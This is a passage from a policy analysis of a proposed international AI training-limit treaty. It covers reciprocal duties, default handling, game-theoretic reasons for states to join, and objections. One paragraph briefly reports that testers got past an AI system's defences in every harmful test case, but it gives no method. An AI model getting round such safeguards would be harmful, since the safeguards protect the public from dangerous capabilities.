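| Month 6, then yearly | Pay the next year's chip levy in advance and guarantee access to existing models | Sell chips and chipmaking machines to the leading states | The duty to sell lapses |
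| Year 3 | Publish older models that developers could now match under the cap, if they pass safety tests | Keep markets open to the leading states' AI services | The duty to keep markets open lapses |
| Year 5 | Accept votes on thresholds and on ending the limit, with a majority needed in each group | Accept the same votes | Other members may leave without the usual year's notice |

A panel of judges from states outside the dispute would decide whether a state had defaulted. The parties to the Montreal Protocol likewise decide together what to do when a developing country reports that promised help has not come.

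Suppose Norland, the leading state in the earlier examples, refuses to pay the levy in month 18. The panel confirms the default and gives Norland 60 days to pay. Norland still refuses, so Estria, which makes chips in this version, stops selling to it. If Norland's chips last four years and it normally replaces a quarter of them each year, a year without deliveries leaves it with three-quarters of its computing power. Sales resume once Norland pays, and no state gains the right to train a larger model in the meantime.

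Article 4.7 of the climate convention also ties one side's performance to the other's, but one side's failure there reduces the other's duty to protect the climate. In the AI treaty, a dispute over money or access would leave the training limit in place.

The panel could not force Estria to stop selling, though. *Governing dual-use technologies* observes that many international bodies have no enforcement powers and have to rely on other institutions. American allies that make chips might not want to punish the United States, and China is building its own supply chain.

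### Objections to the bargain

Leading states may refuse to join an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats the choice as a game in which a state weighs an agreement against a race, given its chance of winning, the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version, the agreement is worth 1 to a hypothetical state, Norland, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Norland puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe at 80 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, times the value of winning, so Norland should join unless winning is worth more than about 1.4 times as much as the agreement.

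A frontier state is less likely to join if it must repay other states. If the levy and the other concessions cut the agreement's value to Norland from 1 to 0.9, Norland should refuse once winning is worth more than 1.25. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might rationally join. But they add that a trailing state could offer concessions to a reluctant leader, the reverse of the bargain sketched here. A leader that greatly fears a catastrophe might join and pay, while one that does not might join only if it received privileges.

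Sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut off abusers, but these safeguards are imperfect. Finke describes an open test in which several people got past a system's defences in all ten harmful test cases within five days. Published weights would be even harder to control, and chips could train forbidden models if inspectors lost track of them. Because the leader can withdraw access, it is safer to share than weights or chips but less reliable as repayment. Money avoids much of this conflict, although a recipient could spend it on chips.

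The most serious danger of letting duties lapse is that the whole limit could collapse. If Norland resumed training and the limit lapsed, Estria might start a large run because it feared Norland, and others might follow because they feared Estria. Sudia, which has no frontier AI, would gain the right to train models it cannot afford and would face the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else. It would therefore have good reason to keep the limit even after Norland had broken it. Norland would know this, so the threat to let the limit lapse might not deter it, just as non-nuclear states could not credibly threaten to let the NPT expire in 1995.

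Removing the lapse from the first row would avoid that collapse, but it would bind Estria while Norland raced ahead. The members could instead keep the limit for a year after a breach, stop all chip sales to Norland, and then vote on whether to end the limit. Estria would fall further behind during that year and might not wait for the vote.
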